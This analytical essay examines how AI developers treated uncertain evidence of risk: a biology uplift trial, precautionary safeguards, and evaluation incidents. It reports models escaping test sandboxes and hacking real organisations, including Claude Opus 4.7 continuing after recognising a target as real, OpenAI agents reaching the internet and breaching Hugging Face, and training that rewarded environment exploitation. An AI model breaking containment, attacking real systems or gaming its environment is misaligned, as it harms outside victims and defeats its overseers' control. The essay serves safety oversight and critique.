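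To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the study in a statistical model.

| What they estimated | Success with AI relative to success without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the three core tasks, from the raw counts | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Finishing the three core tasks, from the combined model | 1.32 times | 0.69 to 2.35 |
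| Finishing a typical task of this kind, from the combined model | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The often-quoted estimate of about 1.4 times comes from the last row. The estimate's interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half, and under the model, the probability that AI helps at least a little is 85.5%. If 1,000 novices tried the three core tasks without AI, about 66 would finish, based on the internet group's rate. The middle row implies that about 87 would finish with AI, but the true number could plausibly be from 46 to 155.

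Other results also suggest modest help. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members grew the cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. But the researchers chose the combined model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than an analysis planned in advance. There was also evidence against a large effect. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences, people who used them more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

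The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks. It is poor evidence that they gave no help, and it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial may also understate how hard the work would be for a real attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the steps into one project.

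Anthropic evidently did not treat the null result as a reason to relax its safeguards. The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra protections against biological misuse. Five months after the trial was published, Anthropic applied the same kind of protections to Claude Opus 5, although it found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model was capable enough to need them, according to the model's system card. In September it went further and judged that its next model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

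### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic had followed the same reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore added filters that block dangerous requests and strengthened its protection against theft of the model.

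OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the agent as highly capable in biology and applied the safeguards its rules require at that level.

These decisions are good evidence that companies don't always treat missing proof as a reason to do nothing. The uncertainty seems to have led to the safeguards, since Anthropic had released its earlier models without them when it could rule the danger out. Neither company was responding to a disaster, and both acted a year before the break-ins.

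The precautions were also a fairly small burden, and neither company cancelled a product. A filter inconveniences some biologists, but the company can still sell the model to everyone else, so even a small chance of grave harm justifies the filter.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its rules. It paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began to release the model, giving only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. The warning was correct by OpenAI's own standard, and if the company had waited for proof, it would have tightened controls more than three weeks later.

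Astra is a weaker example of caution without a prior failure, because OpenAI gave the warning 17 days after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some critics thought the models behind that breach had already passed the critical threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) explains that this was hard to settle because the threshold refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and exploiting one such flaw may not be enough to meet it. A company that interprets its own vague threshold can announce a danger early, as OpenAI did with Astra, or choose not to announce one even after a real break-in.

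Safeguards adopted without proof can also reduce the incentive to look for proof. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains that once the protections for a given level are in place, it matters less exactly whether a model has reached that level, so it may discuss the question in less detail. This is sensible for one release, but over many releases nobody may learn whether the filters are stopping a real danger or only inconveniencing biologists.

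### A record that nobody had checked

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs of the company's hacking tests. From April to July 2026, the tests appeared to have harmed nobody outside the company. Anthropic began searching its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, to see whether anything similar had happened.

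In these tests, a model had to find a secret hidden on another computer. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

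Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic would therefore have received no complaints whether or not its models were breaking into systems, so the absence of complaints was not evidence that the tests were safe.

A modest check of the records might have made matters worse. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had only about a 4% chance of finding one, and would probably have reported that everything was fine. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have been far more informative, because it would have exposed the fault before any model used it. Anthropic lists that test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

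The clean record probably affected decisions. Anthropic ran these tests without its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly sealed. It kept running them for months because it saw no sign of trouble, and it stopped them on the day it found some. Nothing indicates that anyone at Anthropic knew about the problem earlier and used the clean record as an excuse.

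Anthropic looked for incidents only after a vivid failure at OpenAI. Its search identified all three within two days, and its response was proportionate, since pausing a set of tests does less harm than breaking into more companies. The failure at OpenAI therefore corrected some complacency at a competitor, which we would not expect if people responded to such failures with only panic or indifference.

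Anthropic also found some reassurance in the results. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and notes that its newest model stopped once it identified the target as real. But that was a single run, and a model that stops only half the time would have a 50% chance of doing the same. Anthropic concedes that the three cases were not a controlled comparison. Its operational explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model identified the system as real in all four of its runs and kept attacking it.

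### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's record before its breach was not clean, because employees had already seen problems. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that tests were poorly supervised. The executives replied that the models had to come out on time, and according to the employees, the company added no security measures.

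OpenAI's own investigation supports part of this account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and no one stopped the evaluation after an alert in June. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

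The earlier escapes were near misses, since they had done no known damage, and OpenAI may have been in an early stage of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance at NASA. But in the exchanges that The New York Times describes, the executives cited the release schedule and did not argue that the tests had been safe so far. This makes it one of the stronger cases for the view that interests determine decisions.

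The two employees' emails alone would not show that the executives were careless, because reporters look for the warnings that came true. The escapes in May are harder to dismiss, because the team had seen that the containment did not work. Fixing it before continuing would have delayed a release, but a delay is minor compared with letting an agent trained for hacking onto the open internet. OpenAI's spokesman told the newspaper that the company took such concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

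### From "very low" to "low"

AI companies also use clean results in the overall risk ratings they publish with new models. On 24 July 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk that the model would cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions as "very low". On 1 September, it rated the same risk as "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of its next model. In their system card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of what models had done in cybersecurity tests.

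The models' test scores do not explain the change. In Anthropic's automated audit of bad behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic had given its "very low" rating to Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the model with the better audit score received the worse verdict. Anthropic reasonably gave more weight to the break-ins than to the scores. The break-ins showed that its tests and monitoring could miss serious misbehaviour, which is a reason to trust every earlier clean result less.

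The verdict on Opus 5 was already open to doubt when Anthropic published it. The main argument was that Fable 5 posed very low risk and Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies by comparison. Anthropic published the card on the day it identified the three incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5. The card's writers may not have known about them, since the search had begun only the day before.

The verdict on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had relied on the same kind of comparison. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* objects that Anthropic produced no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it was no more capable than Mythos Preview, and instead relied on that older model's risk assessment. The paper argues that the reassurance went further than the evidence, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. When each verdict relies on the last one, a mistake about the first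 model carries over to the rest, and a long series of "very low" ratings contains much less independent evidence than it seems to.

The verdicts are also hard to interpret because the words have no published probabilities attached. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's fuller wording for that model was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", so the risk could rise while the headline verdict stayed the same. Anthropic released both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, so the difference between "very low" and "low" did not determine whether a model was released. This suggests that the verdicts served more to justify the releases than to decide them.

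Reassuring results had a clearer effect on how much testing Anthropic did. It used only automated tests to assess Opus 5's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons. It skipped sessions in which experts try to draw out dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work. Anthropic reasoned that these extra tests were unlikely to change its assessment because Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5.

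But the automated biology tests did not clearly show that Opus 5 was the weaker model. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic based its judgement partly on a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins without human help. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one attempt. Opus 5 made two attempts. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other, in which it produced no output for the last eight hours.

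Thezvi did not accept this as evidence of lower risk, because no smart user would let the model sit idle for eight hours. Two attempts by a model working alone are weak evidence of what a determined person could do with it. An uplift trial would have tested a person working with the model, so it was the test best suited to answering his objection, but Anthropic had skipped it because of the result he doubted.
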